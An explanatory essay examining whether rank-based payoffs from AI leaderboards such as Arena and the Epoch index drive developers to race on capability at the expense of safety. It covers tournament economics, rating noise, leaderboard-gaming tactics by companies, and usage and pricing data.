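# Do Leaderboard Rankings Push AI Developers to Neglect Safety? Rank-Based Payoffs, Racing and the Lognormal Comparison

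## The claim and the terms it depends on

A leaderboard is a public list that ranks AI models by test scores or users' votes. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena) is the most prominent vote-based leaderboard. Users type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one, and the site combines their votes into a ranking. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that consumers, investors and technology companies treat these rankings as a credible sign of a model's quality.

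Frontier developers, the companies whose models are at or near the highest capability available, try to make their models more capable and also to keep them safe. Safety work includes testing for dangerous behaviour, training models against it and guarding against misuse. According to a common argument, leaderboards tilt developers toward capability and away from safety. The argument has four links:

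1. Test scores and votes become ranks.
2. A higher rank earns disproportionately more, in users, investment and attention.
3. Because the rewards are so steep, developers put more money, staff and computing power into capability.
4. Those resources come at the expense of safety.

Worry about a race among developers does not depend on leaderboards. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns of a race to the bottom and cites OpenAI's Charter, in which the company said it was concerned about a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says such a race would end with every company investing less in safety than it would prefer and holding roughly the same position as before. The leaderboard argument adds a particular cause, the extra reward for ranking higher.

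*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published version of the whole chain. It simulates six AI developers, 51 groups of consumers and four types of funder over 40 rounds. Scores influence which developer consumers adopt and where funders send capital, and in each round the developers divide their training budgets among research and development, safety, and product. The simulation shows that the chain can be built into a working model. It is weak evidence about real companies, because Dave and colleagues chose many of its features by hand, including the separate safety budget, and they offer its results as hypotheses for others to test.

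### Steep pay and pay by rank

People who make this argument often confuse two ways for a leader to earn far more than everyone else. Suppose developers A, B and C have models with capabilities of 100, 99 and 98 on some scale. In the first case, a developer's income rises exponentially with its own model's capability. A model at 98 earns $10 million, and income doubles with each additional point. In the second, the three developers split a fixed $100 million by rank, with 70% going to first place, 20% to second and 10% to third. The table shows their incomes in millions of dollars before and after B improves its model by two points.

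| Developer | Capability before | Own-capability pay before | Rank pay before | Capability after | Own-capability pay after | Rank pay after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 99 | 20 | 20 | 101 | 80 | 70 |
| C | 98 | 10 | 10 | 98 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 70 | 100 | | 130 | 100 |

Both arrangements are convex payoffs, meaning that rewards rise in larger steps closer to the top. Only the 70/20/10 split is a rank-based payoff, in which a developer's reward depends on its place among rivals, not on its absolute performance. Economists call a contest with fixed prizes for ranks a tournament. The prize gap is the difference in reward between one rank and the next, here $50 million between first and second and $10 million between second and third. Entrants' effort depends on those gaps and on how much a small lead raises the chance of winning.

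When each developer's income depends on its own capability, B's improvement raises its income by $60 million and leaves A's and C's unchanged. In the tournament, the same improvement raises B's income by $50 million and lowers A's by $50 million. If all three improve by two points, their incomes quadruple under the first arrangement. In the tournament they still earn $70 million, $20 million and $10 million, although each has paid for its improvement.

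Income that rises steeply with a developer's own score, regardless of rivals' scores, can be a stronger incentive than a tournament. A leader who is already sure of first place in the tournament earns nothing extra by moving from 100 to 105. Under the doubling rule, the same five points would raise A's income from $40 million to $1.28 billion. Heavy spending on capability is therefore not by itself a sign that developers are competing for a fixed pool of money.

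Writers on winner-take-all markets tend to define them by both unequal rewards and rivalry. In *Winner-Take-All Markets*, Frank and Cook describe markets where top performers earn vastly more than even close competitors and rewards depend on relative performance. Formal models of leaderboards also assume rivalry, though to different degrees. Hays and colleagues reward a developer only for coming first, but allow for many separate leaderboards, such as one for models below a given price. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) reward a developer for its average win rate against the others. One developer's win is another's loss, so these win rates always average one half. If every model improves equally, costs rise but win rates stay the same.

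The choice between these assumptions matters because a large gap in rank can reflect a small gap in win rate. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the top model on Arena beat the model in 20th place in only 58% of comparisons. That is a modest advantage if income follows the win rate, but it can decide who gets all the income if only the first-place model earns any. Neither paper measures what a rank earns, and Raman and colleagues state that their data do not establish that evaluation causes the patterns they observe among developers.

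### Superstar pay

The economist Sherwin Rosen's 1981 theory of superstars is the standard explanation for why a small difference in quality can lead to a large difference in earnings. As the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* recounts, Rosen set out to explain why first-rank performers earn far more than second-rank ones, although most consumers could barely tell them apart.

His theory rests on two conditions. One seller must be able to serve a large market, as a singer does through recordings. Quantity must also be a poor substitute for quality, as when several mediocre performances do not add up to one excellent one. Together, these conditions turn a small advantage into a large income. An improvement worth $1 a year to each customer is worth $1,000 a year to a seller who can reach a thousand people, and $1 billion a year to one who can reach a billion. Without the second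 condition, buyers could buy more of something cheaper instead, and the premium for quality would shrink.

*The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies this theory to pay inside AI companies. It roughly estimates that pay ranges from $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for a superstar at a frontier developer, who earns more than ten times what most colleagues do. One researcher's idea can reach every user of a model, and ChatGPT alone had almost a billion users in May 2026. Companies also can't easily replace a superstar by hiring more people, because computing power limits how many experiments they can run. Epoch AI gives the example of a company with room for ten large experiments. A superstar gets insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two, but hiring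 more very good researchers mostly produces the same two insights.

The theory fits the pattern of pay, but nobody has tested it properly on AI researchers. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure a researcher's quality, and it lists other reasons for high pay, such as the trade secrets senior people know and the teams they manage.

Applying the theory to whole companies, not just researchers, takes a further step. A developer can sell one model to the entire world, so it seems to meet the condition about market size. But serving each extra customer uses chips that the company could otherwise use for research, whereas replaying a song costs almost nothing.

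Of Epoch AI's two opening examples, the first also shows pay by rank, while the second shows only steep pay. Usain Bolt won the 100-metre final at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds. Had he run slightly slower than the silver medallist, his rival would have taken the gold and the fame, as in a tournament. Taylor Swift earned an estimated $60–70 million from Spotify in 2025, against roughly $5–25 million for other very famous musicians. Epoch AI calculated those sums at a fixed rate per stream, and at a fixed rate Swift's success costs Ed Sheeran money only when her listeners would otherwise have played his songs. Rosen's theory explains why income rises steeply with quality, but it does not require one seller's gain to be another's loss.

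Epoch AI treats the race between companies as a separate, additional force. If the winner could collect trillions of dollars a year, even a slight improvement in a company's odds is worth a great deal to it, which may be why Meta reportedly offered researchers packages of $100 million. Epoch AI concedes that this could push spending beyond what is socially valuable, and compares it to high-frequency traders paying huge sums to trade slightly faster.

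A related comparison uses the lognormal distribution. A quantity is lognormally distributed if its logarithm is normally distributed, which is typical of outcomes produced by multiplying many factors. Someone who is 10% better at each of ten skills that multiply together is about 2.6 times as productive, so small differences in ability become large differences in reward. Epoch AI suggests in a note that researchers' pay may follow this distribution.

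### When investment in capability is too high

Suppose an investment costs a developer *c* and raises its income by *g*. The developer goes ahead if *g* > *c*. Let *L* be what its rivals lose from the investment, minus the value of anything useful they learn from it. Let *O* be the net effect on everyone else, which is positive if users get more than they pay for and negative if accidents hurt bystanders. The investment then benefits the developers as a group only if *g* − *L* > *c*, and it benefits society only if *g* − *L* + *O* > *c*.

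When *L* and *O* are both zero, a developer that considers only its own profit makes the right choice for everybody, however steeply its income rises with capability. Suppose B's two-point improvement costs $15 million. Under own-capability pay, B earns $60 million more and nobody loses. In the tournament, B earns $50 million more, so it still goes ahead, but A loses $50 million and the three developers together are $15 million worse off. Harm to outsiders can produce a similar result without a tournament. If the improvement under own-capability pay also exposed the public to $50 million of expected accident losses, B would still go ahead and society would be $5 million worse off. Developers that consider only their own profit over-invest in capability only when others bear some loss of this kind.

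Business stealing is the part of a firm's gain that is only a transfer from its rivals. In the tournament it is all of B's gain; in most real markets it is only a fraction, because a better product also attracts new customers and serves old ones better. In *Free entry and social inefficiency*, Mankiw and Whinston (1986) worked out how business stealing affects the number of firms that enter a market. Free entry brings in the right number if new firms do not reduce the sales of existing ones, but tends to bring in too many if they do and prices exceed the cost of making one more unit. In one of their examples, three firms would be best for society but seven enter; in another, eight would be best but twenty-six enter. Product variety can reverse the result, since a new firm may offer buyers something worth more to them than its price. Mankiw and Whinston studied entry rather than research budgets,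 so their result applies to AI developers only by analogy.

Direct evidence on research budgets suggests that firms generally spend too little from society's point of view. Research by one firm takes sales from its competitors but also teaches other firms things they can use. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) estimated both effects for American firms. It found that the benefits of shared knowledge outweighed competitors' lost sales, and that the gross returns to society were at least twice the returns to the firm that paid for the research. So showing that AI developers take customers from one another would not be enough to show that they invest too much. Frontier AI could still be an exception if its dangers to outsiders are large enough.

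The main candidate for such a danger is the "hazard externality" described in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that moves faster keeps the benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the added risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one company wipes out what all of them stand to gain, so each of three equal companies counts only its own third of the industry's loss from the hazard its speed adds.

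### Two yardsticks for safety

Safety under-investment means spending less on safety than would be best for a specified group. For developers as a group, the best level is what they would choose together under a rule that bound them all. *The AI Risk Spectrum* relies on this standard when it claims that companies spend less on safety than they themselves would prefer. For example, every developer might move $15 million from safety to capability and end up with less safety but the same rank.

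Society's interest is broader than the companies' joint payoff because it also includes users and anyone an accident might hurt. Gan measures racing against a common rule that maximises that joint payoff, and notes that this rule is not the social optimum, since it leaves out benefits to consumers and losses beyond the companies' own stakes. A joint slowdown might suit the developers but delay better products for users, or it might still leave development too fast for a public that would bear most of the damage from a catastrophe.

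Competition can also push safety spending above the level that is best for the firms jointly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, and considers ordinary failures such as toxic output or bad advice, not catastrophes. The competing businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Fewer accidents lower a business's costs, which helps it take sales from its rivals, so business stealing increases spending on safety. The supplier can still spend too little by either standard, because its customers do not pay it the full value of its safety work.

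## How leaderboards turn scores into ranks, and how developers raise their rank

The simplest way to turn Arena's votes into a list would be to count the share of comparisons each model wins, but a model could then look strong because it happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula that allows for the strength of opponents. It replaced the Elo system, familiar from chess, which relies on the same curve. Each model gets a rating *R*, and the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

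P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

The 400 is a convention from chess that makes a 400-point lead equal to odds of ten to one. For a 10-point lead, 10^(−10/400) is about 0.944, so the chance of winning is 1/1.944, or 51.4%. For a 100-point lead, the same steps give 1/1.562, or 64%.

| Lead in rating points | Share of comparisons the leader should win |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
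| 56 | 58% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The top model's 58% win rate against the model in 20th place, mentioned earlier, thus corresponds to a lead of about 56 points.

Arena uses the formula in reverse to estimate ratings from votes. If A wins 640 of 1,000 comparisons with B, the odds are 640 to 360, which corresponds to a 100-point lead for A. With hundreds of models, Arena finds the set of ratings that makes the whole record of votes most probable. Two models can be ranked this way even if they have never been compared directly. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time.

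In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) list three assumptions behind that prediction: the votes are an unbiased sample, a single scale can measure strength, and a chain of comparisons links every model to every other. They found that Arena had withdrawn 205 of 243 public models from regular comparison without notice, while officially listing only 47 as retired. Withdrawing so many models can break the chains and make older ratings unreliable.

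Leaderboards based on tests start from the share of questions a model answers correctly. When there are many tests, the organisers choose how to combine the results. Some average the scores, while others count how often a model beats its rivals on each test. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains, merges results from more than 50 benchmarks into one number. Whatever the method, the organisers then rank the models, and the ranks don't show how far apart the models are.

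### Noise and ties

A rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes. In 1,000 votes between two equally good models, chance alone could easily give one of them 53%. The 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value 95% of the time, would extend about 3 percentage points, or about 22 rating points, either side of the result. Shrinking that margin to 10 rating points would take about 4,600 votes.

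Hays and colleagues report that Arena typically has tens to hundreds of votes per pair of models, and thousands to tens of thousands per model. A rating draws on all of a model's comparisons, so it is more precise than an estimate based on any one pair's votes. Still, models next to each other on the leaderboard often have ratings too close to tell apart. Arena publishes confidence intervals, but when Hays and colleagues wrote, it did not allow ties, so two models with practically the same rating had to take different ranks.

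The significance of a one-place difference in rank therefore varies within a single list. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports results from a leaderboard for building interactive 3D scenes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first with a rating of 1,271 and an interval from 1,246 to 1,297. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came second with 1,204 and an interval from 1,176 to 1,232. These intervals do not overlap, so Fable was clearly ahead. Claude Opus 5.5 came third with 1,202, which is far too close to Sonnet's rating to show that Sonnet is better. A reader who sees only the ranks cannot tell that the gap between second and third is less reliable than the gap between first and second.

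The same problem affects the Epoch index. In Epoch AI's data for June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro ranked first with 161.29, just ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 161.00. Epoch AI recalculates the index as it adds models and benchmarks, and in a later version Fable 5 led by 162.48 to 161.71. The 90% intervals in that version are roughly 159 to 166 for Fable 5 and 159 to 165 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Which company won a prize for leading the index in June would have depended on when someone checked the index.

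### Short and narrow leads

Leads at the frontier have been short since early 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counted 17 more leaders through June 2026, which held first place for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

These figures somewhat overstate the turnover, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score, however small, as a change of leader. Even the end of GPT-4's long lead is uncertain. In Epoch AI's later data, Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 126.51 to 126.19, but GPT-4's interval runs from about 121 to 130. If Epoch AI counted only statistically significant changes, several leads would be moderately longer.

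Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. By 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, was listing results for its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, and for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the Epoch index with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164. In November, Hong (2026) named two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, as the top pair in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Fable 5's lead lasted less than three months, and the top models have changed at least as quickly since then.

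A model can stay in first place while its lead shrinks. Artificial Analysis found on 17 July that Fable 5 had held first place on the company's index since the model's release, but its lead had fallen from four points to one. The top three models came from different companies and were within three points of each other. Six companies had a model above 50 points, up from two in early June.

Raman and colleagues offer an explanation for this crowding. In their model, developers compete for win rate by dividing a costly investment among capabilities such as coding and mathematics. Developers differ in how efficiently they can improve each capability, so they may end up with different strengths even though they compete on the same leaderboard. Over time, each further investment yields less. A developer that is behind in some capability has more room to improve, and the gaps close if it invests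 there.

To see whether developers behave this way, Raman and colleagues followed 422 models from 59 organisations on Arena between March 2024 and September 2026. Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. When a developer trailed the best rival by 10 more points in a category, its next release gained 4.8 more points there. Part of this could be luck, since an unluckily low rating tends to be followed by a higher one, but the researchers' checks suggest that luck doesn't explain all of it.

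Scores have also moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to 20th place by 61%, and the gap to 50th place by 66%. The number of separate developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4 times, so the narrowing was not just due to leading companies entering more models.

Models with similar overall ratings can have different strengths. Raman and colleagues found that Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's belonged to a different group. In Lee's example from the top of the Epoch index, GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics with 170 but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A company choosing a coding model would have had reason to pick Fable 5.1, even though it ranked second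 overall.

When ratings are this close, a developer can move up several places with a small improvement, or even with no improvement in general capability.

### Testing many variants and publishing the best

Developers often finish training with several versions of a model, each slightly better at different things. Arena has let some developers enter these versions anonymously, see how they score, and publish only one. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Google tested ten between January and March. Singh and colleagues found none from academic laboratories and conclude that Arena had told only some developers about private testing.

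Picking the highest score raises a rating even when all the variants are equally good, because the highest score usually reflects some good luck. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, a 17-point difference that is within the normal range of noise, yet four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That 38-point difference is somewhat more than chance alone would usually produce, so voters probably preferred one version to the other.

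It is less clear how much a developer gains by testing many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated this but report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. A rough calculation suggests that luck alone would add less than either figure. Their ratings have intervals of about 21 points either side, which implies a standard error of about 11. If all variants were identical and their errors independent and normally distributed, the best of two would score about 6 points too high on average, the best of ten about 17, and the best of 27 about 22. A 50-point gain would require much noisier ratings or variants that truly differ in how much voters like them.

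In the second case the developer is choosing a model that people prefer, which is partly what Arena is for. But voters' preferences are not the same as general capability, and the Llama 4 release showed how much the two can differ. When Meta announced the models in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, enough for second place. That score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model people could download. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it changed its policies. The downloadable version later ranked around 32nd. Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of Meta's 27 private variants, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference came from selection and how much from tuning.

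Arena also disputed *The Leaderboard Illusion*. It argued that developers choose how many variants to test, so a company that tests more is not being unfairly favored. It also objected that the simulation treated all variants as draws from one pool with the same average quality. Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, a conflict of interest they disclose. The experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on either side's view of fairness, though it involved only one pair.

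The part of the gain that comes from luck is fairly simple to remove. Hays and colleagues point out that Arena can ignore the votes from private testing and rate the released model on new ones. A variant that was merely lucky would then fall back to its true rating, though one that was better at pleasing voters would keep its advantage.

Testing on Arena also gives developers data, since they see what users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. To measure how much this data helps, they trained models on a fixed amount of material and varied how much of it came from Arena. Raising Arena's share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It did little to improve performance on other tasks.

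### Entering copies

A developer can exploit noise without private testing by publicly entering the same model more than once. Hays and colleagues compare each copy to an extra lottery ticket. If *n* developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 1/*n* chance of coming first. If one of them enters *k* copies, its chance rises to *k*/(*k* + *n* − 1). With ten developers, entering five copies would raise one developer's chance from 10% to 36%.

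Real models differ in quality, so Hays and colleagues also ran simulations using Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026. They treated those ratings as the true ones, generated new votes at random, and recorded the best place that any copy of a model reached. Submitting one extra copy raised some models by seven places or more. The gains were larger in specialised rankings, such as coding, where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer, and where many models had similar ratings, which is becoming more common.

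They propose making developers rank their own entries in advance. If a model then scored higher than one its developer had placed above it, Arena would lower the higher score to match. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks the first above the second. If the second gets lucky, Arena cuts its score to match the first's, so the extra copy gains the developer nothing. The method doesn't require Arena to detect which models are copies, but it gives developers some reason to misreport. A developer whose weaker model could win a separate ranking, such as one for downloadable models, might place that model first to protect its score from an unlucky result for the stronger one.

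### Training on the test

On leaderboards with fixed tests, developers can train a model on the test questions or on similar material. Training on similar material is common and often within the rules. Outsiders have trouble detecting either practice because most leading developers do not publish their training data.

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many parts of a test a developer would have to train on to reach first place. They treated each part as a voter and each model as a candidate, so training on one part is like bribing one voter. They applied the method to results for 22 models on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, and for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 difficult tasks.

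The number of subjects or tasks a model would need to train on depends heavily on how the leaderboard combines scores. If the leaderboard averages them, the median model would need to train on 16 of the 57 MMLU subjects, or 28%. If it uses the mean win rate, which is the average share of rivals a model beats on each subject, the number rises to 44.5, or 78%. On BIG-Bench Hard, the median model would need 13 of the 24 tasks under averaging and 22 under the mean win rate.

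A large jump on one task counts in full toward an average score. Raising one of ten scores from 40% to 100% adds six points to the average, which may be enough to pass every close rival. Under the mean win rate, a model that already beats 90% of its rivals on a task can raise its win rate there by at most 10 points, however high its score goes.

These medians cover all the models on each list, including weak ones that start far behind. A frontier model near the top would usually need to train on fewer tasks. The calculation also assumes that a model trained on a task will rank first on it. It measures how easily developers could rig a leaderboard, not how often they do.

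### The overtaking game

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, ask when developers would find it worthwhile to tune their models for a test. In their model, each developer starts with a fixed level of general capability, which its rivals know but the leaderboard's organisers do not. It then chooses how much effort *e* to put into tuning that raises its score on this test alone. It receives the reward for its rank, minus the cost of the effort:

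payoff = R_rank − c(e)

Chen and colleagues assume that a more capable model scores higher for the same effort, that tuning has diminishing returns, and that a weaker model finds it no easier to catch up at higher scores. Suppose every developer begins with no tuning. The developer in place *r* can gain by overtaking the one directly above it if

c(effort needed to overtake) < R_(r−1) − R_r

The right-hand side is the prize gap. In the earlier tournament, first place earns $70 million, second $20 million and third $10 million, so the gap between first and second is $50 million. If B can pass A with $15 million of tuning, it will. A has the more capable model and can retake first place with less tuning than B used. The two may keep overtaking each other until another step would cost B more than it could win. B then does best to stop tuning altogether. But that leaves A paying for tuning it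 no longer needs, and when A cuts back, B can profitably overtake again.

Theorem 4.6 in the paper shows that this instability is general. The proof begins by supposing that a stable outcome exists, meaning one in which no developer could gain by changing only its own effort. Chen and colleagues show that the ranking in such an outcome would have to follow true capability. The least capable developer would then be last however much it tuned, so it would not tune. The developer above it would be safely ahead without tuning, so it would not tune either. The same reasoning applies all the way up the list, so no developer would tune. But if any prize gap is worth more than the effort of overtaking, some developer would gain by starting to tune, so the outcome could not have been stable.

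The theorem and its proof show that large gaps in reward cause the race, though the paper's text wrongly suggests in two places that flat rewards or small gaps do. If passing A cost B $60 million and passing B cost C $12 million, nobody would tune, and the ranking would reflect capability.

The theorem covers only pure strategies, in which each developer picks a single level of effort. It does not rule out a stable pattern in which developers choose at random among several levels. It also assumes that scores contain no noise and that every developer knows how capable its rivals are. Chen and colleagues list noisy tests and uncertainty about rivals among the topics for later work.

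The instability comes from the sudden jump in reward when one model passes another. If each developer's income depended only on its own score, each could choose its best level of tuning without regard to the others. The race also weakens when rewards depend on rivals but change smoothly. In Raman and colleagues' model, narrowly passing a rival raises a developer's win rate only slightly, and they prove that a stable outcome exists when the returns to investment diminish fast enough. Whether real developers face a sudden jump or a smooth change depends on what a higher rank earns them.

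When scores are close together, developers can overtake each other more easily, so a given difference in prizes between ranks is more likely to set off a race. Chen and colleagues expect the problem to be worst on tests that nearly every leading model has mastered and on new tests where all of them still do badly, because scores bunch together in both cases.

The theorem supports only part of the third link in the leaderboard argument. It shows how prizes for rank can keep developers spending on their position. But in the model, developers spend on tuning for one test, their general capability stays fixed, and they have no safety budget to cut. Tuning could take staff and computing power from safety work or capability research, or from neither if it needs few resources.

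### Tuning every model before the test

Chen and colleagues also analyse a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the organisers give every model the same amount of extra training on material of that kind before testing it. Extra training has diminishing returns, so a developer that has already tuned its model gains little, while one that has not done so catches up. Any further tuning then brings only small improvements.

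They tried it on five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, using Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They used a model's size as a stand-in for its capability, trained each model for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples each, and fitted a curve to its scores. Without the remedy, 18 extra training steps were enough to change at least one model's rank. Once every model had been trained for 3,000 steps, changing a rank would take at least 384,668 more.

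The second number is an extrapolation more than a hundred times beyond the longest training that Chen and colleagues ran, so small errors in the fitted curves could change it a lot. Its direction is easier to trust than its size. Scores in these curves rise with the logarithm of training, so closing a given gap means multiplying the training a model has already had by a fixed factor. Chen and colleagues report similarly shaped curves on eight other benchmarks, but all the models come from one family.

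In one worked example, about four units of shared tuning are enough to deter a developer that would be willing to put in 1,000 units of effort to gain a place. The formula behind that figure is exact only up to a constant factor, so it suggests only that organisers might need far fewer than 3,000 steps.

The remedy would be harder to use on frontier models. Organisers would have to pay for the extra training and get permission to train models that developers keep private. They would also need suitable training material, which is easier to find for a fixed test than for Arena, where users can ask anything. The results would mean something slightly different too, because a model that learns quickly from the extra training could beat one that was better without it.

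Tune-before-test also leaves the prizes as they are. First place would still earn $50 million more than second, but a developer would have to build a more capable model to get there, rather than just tune for the test. The ranking would be more informative for buyers, but the change would not protect safety budgets. If capability research competes with safety work for the same people and computing power, it could increase the pressure on those budgets.

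## What a higher rank earns

The second step in the argument is that a higher rank earns disproportionately more. If so, the difference in reward between one rank and the next should grow toward the top. A developer that climbs a leaderboard might gain usage, revenue, a higher company valuation, or a better chance of being first to build far more powerful AI. The evidence is strongest for usage and gets weaker in that order.

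### Usage

The most detailed public data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. It reports how many tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, each model handles. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) analyses these figures for 2025, along with records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service showing which models individual firms used between July 2023 and June 2025. The paper measures capability with the Artificial Analysis index, which covered models responsible for 87% of OpenRouter's tokens. OpenRouter's shares don't represent the whole market, because its customers are disproportionately young app companies, about half of its recent usage was programming, and its data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly.

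The most-used models and developers changed quickly. The ten most-used models in December 2025 handled about 60% of tokens. The same ten had handled about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. Among developers, Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, and Google's reached just over 40% by midyear. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, gained a large share in late August with Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model.

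Usage was also unequal at any one time. The largest developer handled 25–50% of tokens and the second largest 15–30%, while those in sixth to tenth place together handled 5–15%, or 1–3% each. The gaps between ranks grow toward the top, but many lists of company sizes look like that when sorted. Because this list ranks developers by usage, it does not show what a place on a leaderboard earns.

Raman and colleagues come closer, because they matched OpenRouter's usage data to Arena's ratings for models covering 71% of tokens. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the observed tokens. Being near the frontier evidently correlates with use, but this is weak evidence about the value of being first, because 150 points is a wide band. A model 150 points behind would still win about 30% of comparisons with the leader. When Hays and colleagues wrote, 20th place was only about 56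 points behind, so more than 20 models could have shared that 70%.

Usage has also spread out as ratings have moved closer together. Raman and colleagues calculated an "effective number" of developers, which is four if four developers have equal shares and lower if one of them dominates. Between January 2025 and August 2026, this number grew by a factor of 2.7, and the effective number of models grew by a factor of 2.4. Both would have fallen if a growing share of usage had gone to the top place.

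Tunguz, a technology investor, used a narrower definition of the frontier, counting only models that scored within 10% of the week's best model on the Artificial Analysis index. By that definition, about 84% of the tokens handled by OpenRouter's top models went to models outside the frontier. In one week of August 2026, six models handled 80% of the volume. They scored about 77% as high as the frontier and cost about a fortieth as much as Claude Fable 5. These figures probably understate frontier use, since they leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They are still compatible with Raman and colleagues' 70%, because a model can be within 150 Arena points of the leader and well behind it on harder tests.

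Demirer and colleagues saw the same pattern in December 2025. The best available model scored above 0.7 on their version of the index, but about 90% of tokens went to models scoring 0.6 or less. Buyers wanted more capability for some tasks than for others. The models they used for programming scored 0.51 on average, compared with 0.32 for translation.

Individual firms, by contrast, tend to use mainly one model. In the Azure records, slightly more than half of firms used a single model in a given month in mid-2025. Most of the others sent over 90% of their usage to one model and seemed to be just testing the rest. A small advantage can therefore win a firm's whole account, but firms have different needs, so they don't all choose the same model. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure were OpenAI's at the time, so many of these firms were choosing among one company's products.

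### Why tokens and spending can diverge

Token shares are a poor guide to income because prices differ so much. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports the average prices that customers paid after discounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $1.96 per million tokens and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about $0.15. Claude handled roughly one and a half times as many tokens, so customers spent about 20 times as much on it.

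A model's share of tokens can rise while its share of spending falls. Suppose a premium model handles 100 million tokens at $10 per million, and a cheap one handles 900 million at $0.50 per million. The cheap model has 90% of tokens but 31% of spending. If its developer halves the price and usage grows by 50%, its share of tokens rises to 93% and its share of spending falls to 25%.

There is a similar gap between frontier models and the rest in data from Ramp, whose corporate cards and payment software record what American businesses buy. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the most capable lines from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 45% of tokens in about September 2026, down from a peak of 53% in August. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that frontier models accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7%. The months differ, and the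 October list includes a newer OpenAI model, but if both shares applied to the same month, a frontier token would cost about 2.8 times as much as other tokens on average.

Demirer and colleagues also estimated that, across 152 models, each extra point on the 100-point version of the index went with a price about 3.9% higher. At that rate, ten more points raise the price by 48%, and 18 points double it. This payoff is convex, but in this estimate it depends on a model's own score, not on whether the model ranks first or fifth. The estimate also covers prices, not profits, and more capable models often cost more to run.

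The score alone explained only about a tenth of the variation in prices. Whether a model was open mattered more. Open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, cost about 87% less than closed models with similar scores, partly because many companies can compete to host them. Despite the discount, their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to only 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Many buyers evidently pay for things the index doesn't measure, which Demirer and colleagues suggest may include brand, privacy and customer support.

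### Spending on a top-ranked model

Claude Fable 5 offers the most direct comparison of rank with earnings. In July 2026 it led the Artificial Analysis index by one point. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that over about a month that summer, it accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of its spending. Fable 5 brought in about 75% as much as Sol in July, but because it cost about twice as much per token, businesses used about three-eighths as many tokens.

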